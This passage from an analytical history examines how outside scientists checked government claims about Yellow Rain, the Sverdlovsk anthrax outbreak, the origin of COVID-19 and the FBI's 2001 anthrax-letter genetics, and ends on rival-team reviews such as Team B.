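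Steinbruner's proposal has a partial precedent. From 1969 until the 1990s the army's medical laboratory at Fort Detrick did its biodefence research largely in the open. Foreign scientists worked there, and a joint project with Argentina produced a vaccine for a haemorrhagic fever. Okutani doubts that other governments would have allowed trials of drugs from a classified programme. But the laboratory was military, so its record is better evidence for openness than for control by health officials. American openness also did not stop the Soviet Union from expanding its weapons programme in the same years.

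Gerald Epstein, a security specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, defended a limited role for secrecy when he testified to a House subcommittee in March 2007. In *Evaluating Classified Biodefense Research*, Aftergood (2007) quotes him as saying that the "heavy presumption of openness" in biology should continue, because disease kills millions of people a year and restricting knowledge could lead to more deaths. But he thought openness could not be absolute, because there were determined enemies with a known interest in biological weapons. He also said classified work made up a much smaller part of American biodefence than many people suspected.

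An example in Okutani's paper supports him. Researchers at the centre found a weakness in the water supply that a small change to official standards would remove. They told the responsible department, which could then revise the standards without announcing why. The 1970 task force had accepted this kind of secrecy for military weaknesses. A health agency working entirely in public would have found it hard to handle the problem this way.

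That exception covers the findings on signatures, from which an attacker could learn what to hide, but it does not cover everything officials kept secret about Bacchus. The Pentagon could have published how many people worked on the plant, what training they had, how often they failed and what help they received. An attacker would have learned little from those facts, and outside biologists could have used them to judge whether building the plant was as easy as officials claimed.

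## Outside scientists testing claims without access: Yellow Rain, Sverdlovsk and COVID-19

When a government alleges an actual attack or accident, outsiders have more evidence than they had with Bacchus, because such an event leaves residues, sick people and witnesses that the government does not fully control. Independent scientists have tried to use this evidence in disputes over alleged poison attacks in South-East Asia, an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet Union and the origin of COVID-19.

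### The Yellow Rain accusation

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in South-East Asia, which he blamed on Soviet-backed forces. The toxins were trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce. Most of the alleged victims were Khmer Rouge soldiers in Cambodia or Hmong, a highland people of Laos whom the CIA had once armed. Many described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that fell like rain. In *The Yellow Rain Affair*, Meselson and Robinson (2008) count some 400 alleged attacks in the two reports the State Department later sent to Congress.

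The evidence was much thinner than Haig implied. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) reconstructs it from declassified memos and telegrams. When Haig spoke, the toxin finding rested on one test of one leaf-and-stem sample from Cambodia, and an official had noted mould growing on the sample. Khmer Rouge officials could not explain how anyone had spread a poison there, since they had seen no spraying aircraft or chemical shells. A State Department doctor who examined the patients attributed their illness to malaria or other natural disease, and possibly battle fatigue.

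Army intelligence analysts thought it "ill-advised" to publish the result before a second laboratory had confirmed it. Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, advised Haig to keep it from the press so that the eventual announcement would have the most impact. The government did not ask the National Academy of Sciences or the president's science adviser to evaluate the evidence first.

### Pollen and bees

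Refugees handed in dozens of samples of the supposed poison, nearly all of them small yellow spots or powder scraped from leaves and bark. American laboratories tested these for almost three years without identifying their main component. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, put one under an ordinary microscope and saw pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 yellow samples from alleged attacks, and all were mainly pollen.

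American officials replied that the Soviets must have added the pollen to help the poison lodge in the lungs. One army analyst called it a "clever mixture". Twenty years later, CIA analysts reasoned similarly about the wall that blocked the route of Curveball's trucks.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, obtained samples from Australian and Canadian government scientists and took them to Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution. She found that the pollen came from plant families common in South-East Asia, and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. A weapon from a Soviet factory should have been more uniform. In April 1983 Meselson and a colleague brought together government and university experts. One of them suggested telephoning Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees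 in Thailand, and Seeley concluded that the spots were bee faeces.

Scientists could easily test his explanation without secret files. Bees digest the contents of pollen grains and excrete the empty shells, and the grains in the samples were empty. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert watched wild bees leave their nests and, within minutes, cover an acre or more with yellow spots. The bees flew so high that people below could easily miss them. In 1976 Chinese villagers had also mistaken bee faeces for poison from aircraft. Chinese scientists published the correct explanation the next year, but Western investigators did not learn of it until 1983.

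### The toxin tests and the interviews

Bee faeces are harmless, so the accusation now depended on the toxin tests and the refugees' testimony. Nearly all the positive tests came from one laboratory at the University of Minnesota. A trace of toxin left on glassware can produce a false positive, and the Minnesota laboratory had worked with much larger amounts of the same toxins for years.

The US Army's chemical laboratory spent about a year developing a more reliable method, then tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found trichothecenes in none of them. Porton Down found none in about 70 samples, and Swedish and French defence laboratories found none either. The most direct comparison involved a yellow powder from Laos in which Minnesota had reported 143 parts per million of one toxin, its highest reading. The army and Porton each tested a portion of the same powder and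 found nothing, although their methods could have detected as little as a few parts per million.

Defenders of the accusation argued that the toxins had broken down in storage. Meselson and Robinson reply that the pure toxins are stable, and that no experiment seems to show them decaying in samples stored this way. But the toxins disappear quickly in the body. Army researchers who injected monkeys with the main toxin concluded that a blood test for its breakdown product would be useful only for the first six hours. Most of the Hmong refugees who gave blood did so weeks after the alleged attacks, so Minnesota's positive results are hard to explain even if the attacks were real.

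Natural contamination was another possibility. Canadian investigators took blood from 270 people in Thailand and found trichothecenes in five who had not been near any alleged attack. But *The 'Bee Feces' Theory Undone* (Kucewicz, 1985), a hostile Wall Street Journal column, reported that food and faeces samples Meselson had sent from Thailand all tested negative. That counted against natural toxins as the explanation, but it would also be expected if the Minnesota results were mistaken.

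The interviews had problems too. Early interviewers spoke almost entirely to refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, and the army's interpreters left out people who might have disagreed. In November 1983 a joint team from the Defense and State Departments began questioning refugees more carefully. One man who had described attacks seen "with his own eyes" now said others had told him about them. Three neighbouring families could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months, although officials had claimed that secret intelligence confirmed the exact dates in such reports. Robinson and colleagues found that only five of 217 interviews matched the set of symptoms that Haig's report had presented as typical.

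In 1985 the team told Washington that the information on the Hmong was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. The government never acknowledged this publicly, and outsiders learned of it only through freedom of information requests.

Outsiders could explain the yellow spots because friendly governments shared samples, but they could not judge the interviews until officials released the files. Robinson and colleagues gave American government investigators much of the credit for undermining the accusation. Those investigators found the errors, but the administration repeated the charge in 1987.

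### The case for the original charge

Katz and Singer reviewed 8,529 pages of declassified documents and came to a different view. In *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007), they argued that somebody had used chemical or toxin weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. They pointed out that a quarter of the reported attacks did not come from the air, and that 69 took place in Afghanistan, where nobody had observed such bee flights. Some of the samples that tested positive contained no pollen. Bees also could not account for the deaths, or for toxins in the blood, urine or tissue of 26 of the 146 alleged victims whose samples laboratories analysed.

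Katz and Singer divided the evidence into 12 blocks and scored each for its reliability and for how strongly it supported each explanation. On a scale from 0 to 10, deliberate attack averaged 7.6, natural causes 5.4 and fabrication 3. They tried the method on Sverdlovsk first, and also on Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of the television series *Law and Order*. They published their scores and made the documents available, so a critic can change any score and see how the result changes.

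One weakness is that the blocks of evidence are not independent. The records of attacks, the Hmong interviews and the comparison of claims from different countries all depend heavily on what refugees said, so if the refugees were mistaken, all three are unreliable. The drafters of the 2002 NIE on Iraq made a similar mistake when they counted Curveball among "multiple sensitive sources".

Another problem is that many false reports from a war zone would agree with other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths. Refugee reports from 1979 to 1982 agreed with it more than 60% of the time. Suppose there was a battle or flight near a typical village on half of all days. False reports would then match half the time, and if every true report matched, a 60% match rate would mean that only one report in five was true. Vague dates would make accidental matches more common.

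The two sides also disagree about the controls, people with no known exposure whose samples show whether a test gives false positives. Katz and Singer state that every control sample was negative. But Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 report in which the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center listed 24 of 146 controls as positive and concluded that the blood and urine tests cannot serve as evidence of an attack. Katz and Singer give the same number, 146, for alleged victims, so somebody may have confused the two groups. An audit of the original records might settle this, but nobody can repeat the tests because the samples no longer exist.

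Neither side was entirely detached. Katz was a consultant to the State Department, and Meselson had defended the bee explanation for more than twenty years. Katz and Singer concede that they cannot identify the poison, who used it or why. Their strongest argument is that the bee explanation does not cover every report, but that is far from proof that the rest described real attacks. Meselson and Robinson add that nobody recovered a chemical munition. They also quote a retired CIA officer who said that none of the hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers he and his colleagues questioned knew of such weapons. The specific charge Haig made in 1981 has failed, although nobody can rule out every chemical attack in a long war.

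### Sverdlovsk: when the sceptics were wrong

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city closed to foreigners. That October, a Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany reported a germ accident. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city.

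At first the CIA treated an accident there as only one possibility, but by March 1980 the agencies were more certain. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* attributed the outbreak to an accident at the facility and found a "high probability" that the facility still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that biological warfare stocks were involved, but thought the evidence for current production was inadequate.

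Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible on its face because anthrax had occurred among the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution. The CIA asked Meselson to review its evidence, and he was not persuaded. Much of it came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in the city at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Wampler and Blanton suggest that the collapse of the Yellow Rain charge probably added to his doubts. That collapse was a reason to trust the agencies less, but the evidence about Sverdlovsk was different, and some of it was better.

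In 1988 Soviet physicians came to the United States at Meselson's invitation. They described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, the form people get from eating infected meat. Meselson called their account "completely plausible" but wanted a fuller investigation. The following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account.

The length of the outbreak had misled people on both sides. New cases appeared for about six weeks, while specialists believed that inhaled anthrax caused illness within days. A continuing supply of bad meat seemed to fit better, and even the American analysts thought that some of the later victims must have eaten it. But experiments on monkeys, published openly from the 1950s onwards and available to both sides, had shown that spores could survive in the lungs for weeks before causing disease.

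The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but pathologists in Sverdlovsk kept notes and tissue from their autopsies. Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues (1993), in *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak*, reported that all 42 bodies had the chest damage typical of inhaled anthrax. Only nine had inflamed lymph nodes in the abdomen, so the evidence showed that the victims had breathed in the spores.

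### Mapping the victims

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and again in 1993. President Yeltsin had by then said that the KGB had admitted military responsibility, but the chairman of his own disarmament committee questioned this. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, describe how the team looked for evidence that did not depend on either man's word:

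- They began with a government list of 68 people who had died, which officials had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. They checked it against gravestones, autopsy notes and hospital lists.
- They interviewed relatives and survivors to find out where each patient had lived and worked.
- They then plotted where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running south from Compound 19.

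Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip helped establish the date. They had attended military reserve classes inside it from Monday 2 April, and went home each evening. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that Monday. It did not do so again before the first people fell ill on 4 April, and it came from that direction in fewer than 2% of reports for the rest of the month. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away.

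The victims' locations lined up with the wind on a single day, which contaminated meat would not explain. The team concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April, essentially what American intelligence had said in 1980. The weather records came from an archive in Colorado, but they were of little use until the victims' locations were known.

The study did not establish what the facility had been doing. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. The range is wide because experiments on monkeys gave different results for how many spores it takes to kill. American analysts thought that pounds of spores must have escaped, and William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at the lower figure. The difference matters because a tiny release could have come from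 defensive research, which the treaty allows.

In 1980, the agencies argued that the number of victims implied more anthrax than peaceful work would need. If the lower estimate is right, that inference was unsound, even though the Soviet Union did have a large illegal programme. Later genetic work has not resolved the matter. According to Miller's *Anthrax Mystery*, a team that sequenced bacteria from two victims found an ordinary strain, similar to some that Soviet and Chinese scientists had used for vaccines.

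### COVID-19: split judgements on secret evidence

Whatever the origin of COVID-19 proves to be, scientists studying it have faced obstacles similar to those that outside scientists studying Sverdlovsk faced before 1992. The Chinese government controls the early patient records from Wuhan, where doctors identified the first cases in December 2019, and access to the city's laboratories. American agencies have their own secret reporting and disagree about what it shows.

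The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published a summary of their positions on the origin of COVID-19 in August 2021 and a further report in June 2023. In January 2025 the CIA, previously undecided, announced that it considered a research-related origin more likely than a natural one, but that it had low confidence in this judgment and both remained plausible. Officials told reporters that the change came from a new analysis of existing information, not new intelligence.

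| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural exposure to an infected animal | Low |
| FBI | Laboratory incident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory incident | Low |
| CIA | Research-related | Low |
| One unnamed agency | Undecided | None stated |

Counting agencies on each side is a poor way to read this table. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence, and low confidence means the information is fragmentary, doubtful or poorly corroborated. The agencies did not publish probabilities. Two agencies that put the chance of a laboratory origin at 55% and 45% would appear on opposite sides while hardly disagreeing. The CIA's change could have been equally small. According to the 2023 report, the FBI and the Department of Energy reached their conclusions for different reasons, which it did not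 explain.

All the agencies judged that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon, and almost all judged that nobody had genetically engineered it. In 2023 they had no indication that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had held the virus, or a close ancestor of it, before the pandemic.

Outside scientists can study the virus's genome and the locations of early known cases. In 2022 a group led by the biologist Michael Worobey mapped cases from December 2019, much as Meselson's team had mapped the deaths at Sverdlovsk, and found that they clustered around a market that sold live wild animals. Critics replied that doctors may have found more cases near the market because they were looking there. This objection is hard to settle from outside because many early COVID-19 infections were mild and went unrecorded. The Sverdlovsk team, by contrast, had a nearly complete list of deaths and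 could compare its map with the wind direction.

Chinese scientists have also released genetic data from swabs taken in the market. The data show that animals capable of catching the virus had been there, but not that any of them was infected. Nobody has published a positive test from a market animal, or a laboratory record of the virus from before the outbreak.

Public statements have sometimes been firmer than the agencies' assessments. In April 2025 the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19. Two months later a World Health Organization advisory group reported that the available evidence favoured a natural spillover from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak. China had not given the organisation hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about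 work and safety in the city's laboratories.

The US government holds some of the missing evidence. As in the Cuban dispute, it could describe its sources without naming them. It could also publish the scientific arguments that persuaded the FBI and the Department of Energy, so that biologists could check them. But even with full access to the American files, biologists would still not know what the Wuhan laboratories' own records contain.

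## The anthrax letters and the later review of the FBI's science

Scientists studying Sverdlovsk and Wuhan needed evidence controlled by foreign governments. After the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, the government held the letters and the spores, and it could compel most of the laboratories that might have supplied the spores to cooperate. Investigators still took nearly seven years to prepare charges, and their suspect died before a court could hear the case.

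Between 4 October and 20 November 2001, doctors identified 22 cases of anthrax. Eleven of the patients had inhaled spores, and five of those died. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), about 32,000 people started taking antibiotics as a precaution. The FBI recovered four letters. The two postmarked 18 September were addressed to NBC News and the New York Post, and the two postmarked 9 October were addressed to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy.

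To trace the sender, the FBI wanted to know where the spores had come from, but there was no established way to find out. DNA can identify a person because almost everyone's is different, but anthrax bacteria multiply by copying themselves, so flasks in two countries may hold practically identical bacteria. The government also had no list of laboratories that kept anthrax, because a 1996 law required laboratories to report transfers of the bacteria but not possession.

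In August 2002 the attorney general publicly named Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist, as a "person of interest". The Justice Department exonerated him in 2008, after the government agreed to pay $5.82 million to settle his lawsuit.

### From odd colonies to one flask

The genetic investigation went through five steps:

1. Scientists identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which came from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The army's medical laboratory at Fort Detrick, known as USAMRIID, had received the strain and shared it. All other laboratory stocks descended from the army's, so the strain narrowed the search without settling it.
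2. An army technician who grew spores from the letters for an extended period noticed a few colonies with an unusual colour and texture.
3. Geneticists linked these odd colonies to particular mutations.
4. Outside contractors developed tests for four of the mutations, labelled A1, A3, D and E.
5. The FBI built up a repository of Ames samples from 20 laboratories and had the contractors test them for the same four mutations.

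The repository held 1,070 samples, of which the contractors could screen 1,059. All four tests gave clear results for 947 of these. Of those, 876 had none of the four mutations, and only eight had all four.

Seven of the eight came from USAMRIID and the other from a laboratory that had recently received material. The FBI used the submission records to trace all eight to a single flask, RMR-1029, which a microbiologist named Bruce Ivins kept at USAMRIID. The army had filled it in 1997 by pooling 35 batches of spores, which probably explains why it contained several mutations. Microbiologists usually start a stock from a single colony, and such a stock would be unlikely to contain more than one of these mutations. The combination was therefore much more distinctive than any one mutation.

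Few people had had access to the flask, so the match greatly reduced the number of suspects. The FBI was about to charge Ivins when he died of an overdose in July 2008. His lawyer maintained that he was innocent. In August the FBI announced that it had identified the source of the spores and the perpetrator, and a month later its director said the bureau was arranging an independent scientific review. In February 2010, a year before the reviewers reported, the Justice Department concluded that Ivins had acted alone and closed the case.

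### How a test can miss a match

The FBI's argument depended on the claims that the anthrax in the letters resembled RMR-1029 and that no unrelated stock did. The second claim is only as reliable as the tests were at detecting the mutations in stocks that had them.

The FBI had told laboratories to take material from "multiple colonies" without giving a number. The National Research Council committee pointed out that a laboratory could have complied by taking just two. Because each colony grows from a single cell, a sample from two colonies can easily miss a rare mutation. If one bacterium in 200 in a stock carries the mutation, a sample that starts from two bacteria will include no carriers 99% of the time. A sample that starts from 100 will include none 61% of the time, and one that starts from 1,000 will almost certainly include at least one.

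In 2007 the FBI measured the problem by having RMR-1029 itself sampled 30 times under the same instructions. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), an audit for Congress, reports how often each test failed to give a positive result.

| Test | Samples from RMR-1029 that did not test positive, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A1 | 13 |
| A3 | 1 |
| D (the version used in the FBI's analysis) | 6 |
| E | 0 |

The committee counted only 16 of the 30 samples as positive for all four mutations. If another laboratory had owned a flask with the same mixture, a single sample from it would have had a nearly even chance of not testing positive for all four. The FBI had asked for two copies of every sample but generally tested only one.

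GAO's auditors then estimated the chance that each sample in the repository came from a stock containing all four mutations. They found 16 samples, besides the original eight, for which the chance might exceed 1%. Fifteen of the 16 came from the same two laboratories as the eight. The chance for the remaining sample was at most 19%, and three other copies of the same material had tested negative for every mutation.

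This calculation supports the FBI's case, because it suggests that most of the matches the tests missed would have pointed to the same places. But it assumes the mutations were at least as common in other stocks as in RMR-1029 or the letters. If they were rarer, the tests would have missed them more often. The calculation also cannot account for a stock that nobody submitted.

### Samples chosen by possible suspects

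Most laboratories selected and posted their own samples, so the culprit could have been one of the people choosing what to send. The committee thought that FBI agents should have collected the samples if the purpose was to find the source of the letters. When the FBI later searched three laboratories, it gathered another 308 samples, or 29% of all the samples it screened. Of the 71 samples from one of these laboratories, 68 came from the search. Some samples may have been left out innocently, since scientists disagreed about what the instructions required. FBI officials told GAO that they had thoroughly investigated every laboratory that contributed samples.

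Ivins's samples became part of the case against him. In February 2002 he submitted one from RMR-1029, but the repository rejected it because he had used the wrong kind of culture tube. In April he sent a replacement, which tested negative for all four mutations. The FBI had thrown away the rejected sample, but a university laboratory in Arizona had kept a duplicate, which the FBI retrieved in late 2006. The duplicate tested positive for all four mutations. Investigators suspected that Ivins had taken the replacement from a different stock to mislead them.

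The 30 samplings of the flask were a way to check this. Five detected only two of the four mutations, and one detected only one. In its 2010 summary, the Justice Department wrongly stated that all 30 had detected at least three, and concluded that a properly prepared sample could not have missed all four. The department issued a correction in October 2010, while the committee was still at work.

The committee's own calculation put the chance of a complete miss at probably no more than 9.5%, because none of the 30 samples had missed everything. If the chance were higher, there would be less than a 5% probability of getting 30 samples in a row without a complete miss. The second copy of Ivins's replacement had also tested negative. If the two results were independent, the chance of both was at most about 1% (0.095 × 0.095). The committee concluded that the replacement had probably not come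 from RMR-1029, but that the evidence was weaker than the department had claimed.

The assumption of independence may be too favorable to the FBI. The two copies came from the same submission, so a careless choice of material could have spoiled both, and the relevant limit might be closer to 9.5% than to 1%. GAO's auditors found a similar case, in which one stock had produced a sample that was positive on every test and a duplicate that was negative on every test. The scientist responsible told them that he had not followed the instructions when he took the negative sample, although an FBI investigator was present. A stock with all the mutations can therefore produce a completely negative sample without any deception.

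### Related stocks and repeated mutations

The FBI did not hire a statistician to analyse the repository until 2008, after the contractors had finished testing. The resulting report divided the eight full matches by 947 samples and estimated that a full match would occur in about 0.8% of samples. The committee rejected this figure because the samples were not independent. Laboratories had shared, mixed and copied their stocks for twenty years, so some families of bacteria appeared many times and others hardly at all.

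The report also pointed out that seven of the eight matches came from USAMRIID. But USAMRIID had supplied 598 of the 947 samples, so if the eight matches had been scattered at random, at least seven would have been among its samples about one time in seven. The transfer records were better evidence of a link to the flask. An FBI official later told GAO that the bureau had considered the statistical work academic and had not used it in the investigation.

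Another possibility was parallel evolution, in which the same mutation arises separately in different stocks. Someone might have grown the letters' spores from another Ames stock, and the mutations might have appeared as they grew. This would be more likely if the growth conditions favoured those mutations.

GAO looked for signs of this in 119 samples from laboratories that had received nothing, directly or indirectly, from the laboratory holding the RMR-1029 flask since the flask was created. Eight of the 119 had the D mutation, about the same rate as in samples from laboratories that had received material directly. D was therefore poor evidence that a sample descended from the flask. It was also the mutation least firmly tied to the letters, since scientists had found it in only one of the three they examined.

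None of the 119 samples had A1, A3 or E, which is better for the FBI's case. But even if one unrelated stock in 40 had a given mutation, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 119 samples had it. The samples are also weak evidence of what might happen in a newly grown batch. In 2007, a team of scientists advising the FBI recommended experiments on how growing conditions affected the mutations, but the FBI considered these academic too and did not carry them out.

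### What the committee concluded

The committee's main finding was that it was "not possible to reach a definitive conclusion" about the source from the scientific evidence alone. It accepted that the genetic results were consistent with the FBI's conclusion and supported a link between the letters and RMR-1029, but it objected to how certain the Justice Department had been.

| What the Justice Department said | What the committee found |
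|---|---|
| Investigators had "conclusively identified" RMR-1029 as the parent of the spores | The evidence supported a link but did not prove it or rule out other sources |
| The repository was a comprehensive representation of the Ames strain | It might not have covered every laboratory or stock |
| A properly prepared sample from the flask could not have missed all four mutations | It could have, though this was unlikely |
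| The sender must have had "significant technical skill" | There was no scientific basis for estimating the skill or time required |
| Nobody had put an additive in the powder to help it spread | There was no evidence of a silicon-based additive, but some of the silicon was unexplained |

The department's claim about the sender's skill was a threat assessment, and it fitted a suspect who worked with anthrax for a living. The committee rejected the claim because nobody knew how the sender had prepared the spores.

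The FBI had not given the committee a written list of its scientific conclusions, and its officials' briefings differed from the department's public statements. The committee had to work out which claims it was reviewing before it could check them.

### The silicon dispute

Soon after the attacks, a military laboratory detected silicon and oxygen in the spores. A USAMRIID scientist who saw the results suggested that someone might have treated the powder to make it spread more easily. Such treatment would have implied a sophisticated sender, possibly with a government's help.

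Sandia National Laboratories later examined the spores with a more powerful microscope and found the silicon inside the spore coat, whereas an additive would have been on the outside. The USAMRIID scientist withdrew his earlier statements, and the National Research Council committee agreed that there was no sign of a deliberate silicon additive.

The committee received no convincing explanation for why the amount of silicon in the bulk powder from the New York Post letter did not match the amount that scientists had measured in individual spores. Test batches that reproduced other properties of the powder did not reproduce its high silicon content. These findings leave a gap in the account of how the sender made the powder, but they are not evidence of an additive.

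### Papers that arrived late

The FBI initially gave the committee about 9,000 pages. In October 2010 the bureau carried out a security review of the committee's draft report, then asked to provide more material and briefings, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*. The bureau then gave the committee another 641 pages.

The new material described environmental samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the FBI had been investigating a possible link to al-Qaeda. Some of the samples showed traces of Ames DNA, but the results were inconsistent and nobody could grow anthrax from the samples. False positives could explain these results, as they could explain the toxin results from Minnesota in the Yellow Rain dispute. If the traces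 were real, however, the Ames strain had been at a site the repository did not cover. The committee did not have time to settle whether they were real, and thought the complete data deserved a more thorough scientific review.

In November 2010, FBI and Justice Department leaders also told the committee about information that it could assess only by reading classified documents. The committee declined to read them because it did not want to delay its report and had agreed with the FBI that everything it considered would become public. It recommended that somebody else review the classified material, including everything on the overseas site.

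This agreement let the public see the FBI's documents once the committee reported, but it also prevented the committee from judging any evidence that remained secret. The committee learned how much this might matter only when its work was nearly finished.

### GAO's audit and the official replies

Three members of Congress asked GAO to look more closely at the genetic tests and the statistics. GAO took no position on who had sent the letters. According to *GAO to FBI* in Amstat News, a committee of the American Statistical Association reviewed GAO's planned methods and a draft of its report.

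The GAO auditors found that the tests had generally met the FBI's requirements, but that these were minimal. Four contractors had developed the tests in different ways, and one had skipped a standard stage of checking. Two of the contractors had each developed a test for the D mutation, and the two tests gave opposite results for 24 repository samples. One of the eight samples counted as full matches was negative on the D test that the FBI left out of its analysis.

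The contractors had first checked their tests on specially prepared samples, and the tests caught every mutation present above their detection limits. The high miss rate for A1 appeared only in the 2007 experiment, after the FBI had completed about three-quarters of the screening. GAO recommended that the FBI validate future tests under realistic conditions and involve statisticians from the beginning.

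The FBI accepted the recommendations and said it had already made significant progress, partly through a national forensic laboratory with accredited tests. It objected to the term "false negative", arguing that the misses were due to chance in the sampling and did not mean the tests were faulty. GAO replied that it was assessing the whole process, from taking a sample to reporting a result. The FBI's distinction is useful for improving the tests, but it matters less when deciding how much to infer from a lack of other matches, because a missed mutation gives the same negative result whatever the cause.

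After the 2011 review, the FBI and the Justice Department said in a joint statement that science alone rarely solves a case, and that their conclusion rested on the investigation as a whole. This was partly fair, because the committee had not examined the other evidence against Ivins, such as his late hours in the laboratory before the mailings, and had no mandate to do so. But the department had called the genetic link conclusive and used it to narrow the list of suspects. If the link is weaker than the department claimed, the case against Ivins depends more on the other evidence.

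### Help, review and the missing trial

Outside scientists worked on the case from the start, but most were helping the FBI rather than reviewing its work. The bureau had no microbial forensics programme of its own in 2001, so it relied on 29 government, university and commercial laboratories. For several years it also took advice from a group of scientists and agency directors with top-secret clearances. Without this help there would have been little genetic evidence to review. But contractors hired to detect mutations were not responsible for deciding whether the repository was complete or what a match proved.

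As a precaution, the FBI did not tell the contractors where the repository samples had come from. This made the results more independent and helped to prevent errors, because the contractors' expectations about a suspect could not affect their findings.

The Red Team, a group of scientists who advised the FBI in 2007, came closer to being reviewers. They found no serious flaw in the basic methods but wanted to know how sensitive the tests were and how the mutations arose. Their advice led to the 30 samplings of RMR-1029, which are still the best evidence of how often the process missed a mutation. But the FBI could choose which recommendations to follow, and it declined to do the experiments they suggested on growing conditions.

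The National Research Council committee was more independent, since it had not helped to build the case and it published its findings. But the FBI commissioned the review and agreed on its scope, which excluded fingerprints, handwriting and the question of guilt. The committee showed that the Justice Department had overstated the genetic evidence, but not that it had identified the wrong man, and the case stayed closed.

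At a trial, Ivins's lawyers could have hired their own experts and questioned the FBI's scientists under oath. They could also have challenged the genetic and other evidence together, which neither the committee nor GAO had the authority to do. Federal judges may consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence, and the FBI had never calculated one for the process as a whole.

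The most practical criticisms came too late to help. In 2002 the FBI could easily have given laboratories clearer instructions, asked for three copies of each stock and consulted a statistician, but by 2011 nobody could collect the same samples again. The committee still urged the government to keep the remaining spores and the repository, because newer DNA sequencing methods could strengthen or weaken the link to RMR-1029.

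## Rival teams, red cells and devil's advocates

The FBI's outside reviewers arrived too late to improve its anthrax investigation. An agency can instead ask people to challenge its judgement while the question is still open. Intelligence officials call this alternative analysis. Four methods are common, and they differ in what they change.

| Method | Who does the work | What changes |
|---|---|---|
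| Rival team | A second group with access to the same secret evidence | The people, and with them the assumptions |
| Red cell | A small unit that writes deliberately unconventional or adversary-minded papers | The question or the point of view |
| Devil's advocate | A colleague whom a manager assigns to argue the other side | One person's role |
| Structured technique | The original analyst | The procedure for weighing evidence |

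A rival team can add the most independence, because its members may have different training and no attachment to the existing estimate. It is also the easiest method to rig, because somebody has to choose the members. A structured technique avoids that problem but leaves the analyst checking her own work. All four methods usually depend on evidence the agency already has. A rival team that read Curveball's reports without investigating him could have noticed contradictions, but it could not have discovered that he had lost his job in 1995.

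### How Team B came about

The most famous rival team, Team B, assessed Soviet nuclear forces in 1976. Like analysts of biological threats, it had to judge a secretive government's intentions from partial evidence.

The idea came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group from outside government that monitored the intelligence agencies for the White House. Its members included Edward Teller, who had also served on the 1970 task force on secrecy. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes how the board came to believe the NIEs were underestimating Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis". William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the board off by suggesting it first examine an estimate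 then in preparation. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and asked again in April 1976. George Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed.

The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad* (1994) reprints two 1993 articles on the episode, by Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms control official who sued the CIA for the documents, and the historian John Prados. Cahn found that George Carver, a senior CIA official, had foreseen the main difficulty, which was that the board members pressing hardest for a rival assessment already disagreed with the agencies. Carver warned that they might seem to want an organisation "which might reach conclusions more compatible with their thinking".

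There were three B teams. One studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, another studied the accuracy of Soviet intercontinental missiles, and the third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet strategic policy and aims. "Team B" usually refers to the Pipes panel. Bush let a subcommittee of the advisory board suggest members for all three teams, so the people who had complained about the estimates helped choose the reviewers. Prados describes the members and advisers of the Pipes panel as conservatives. Several of them, including Pipes, soon took leading roles in the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned to alert the public to a growing Soviet threat.

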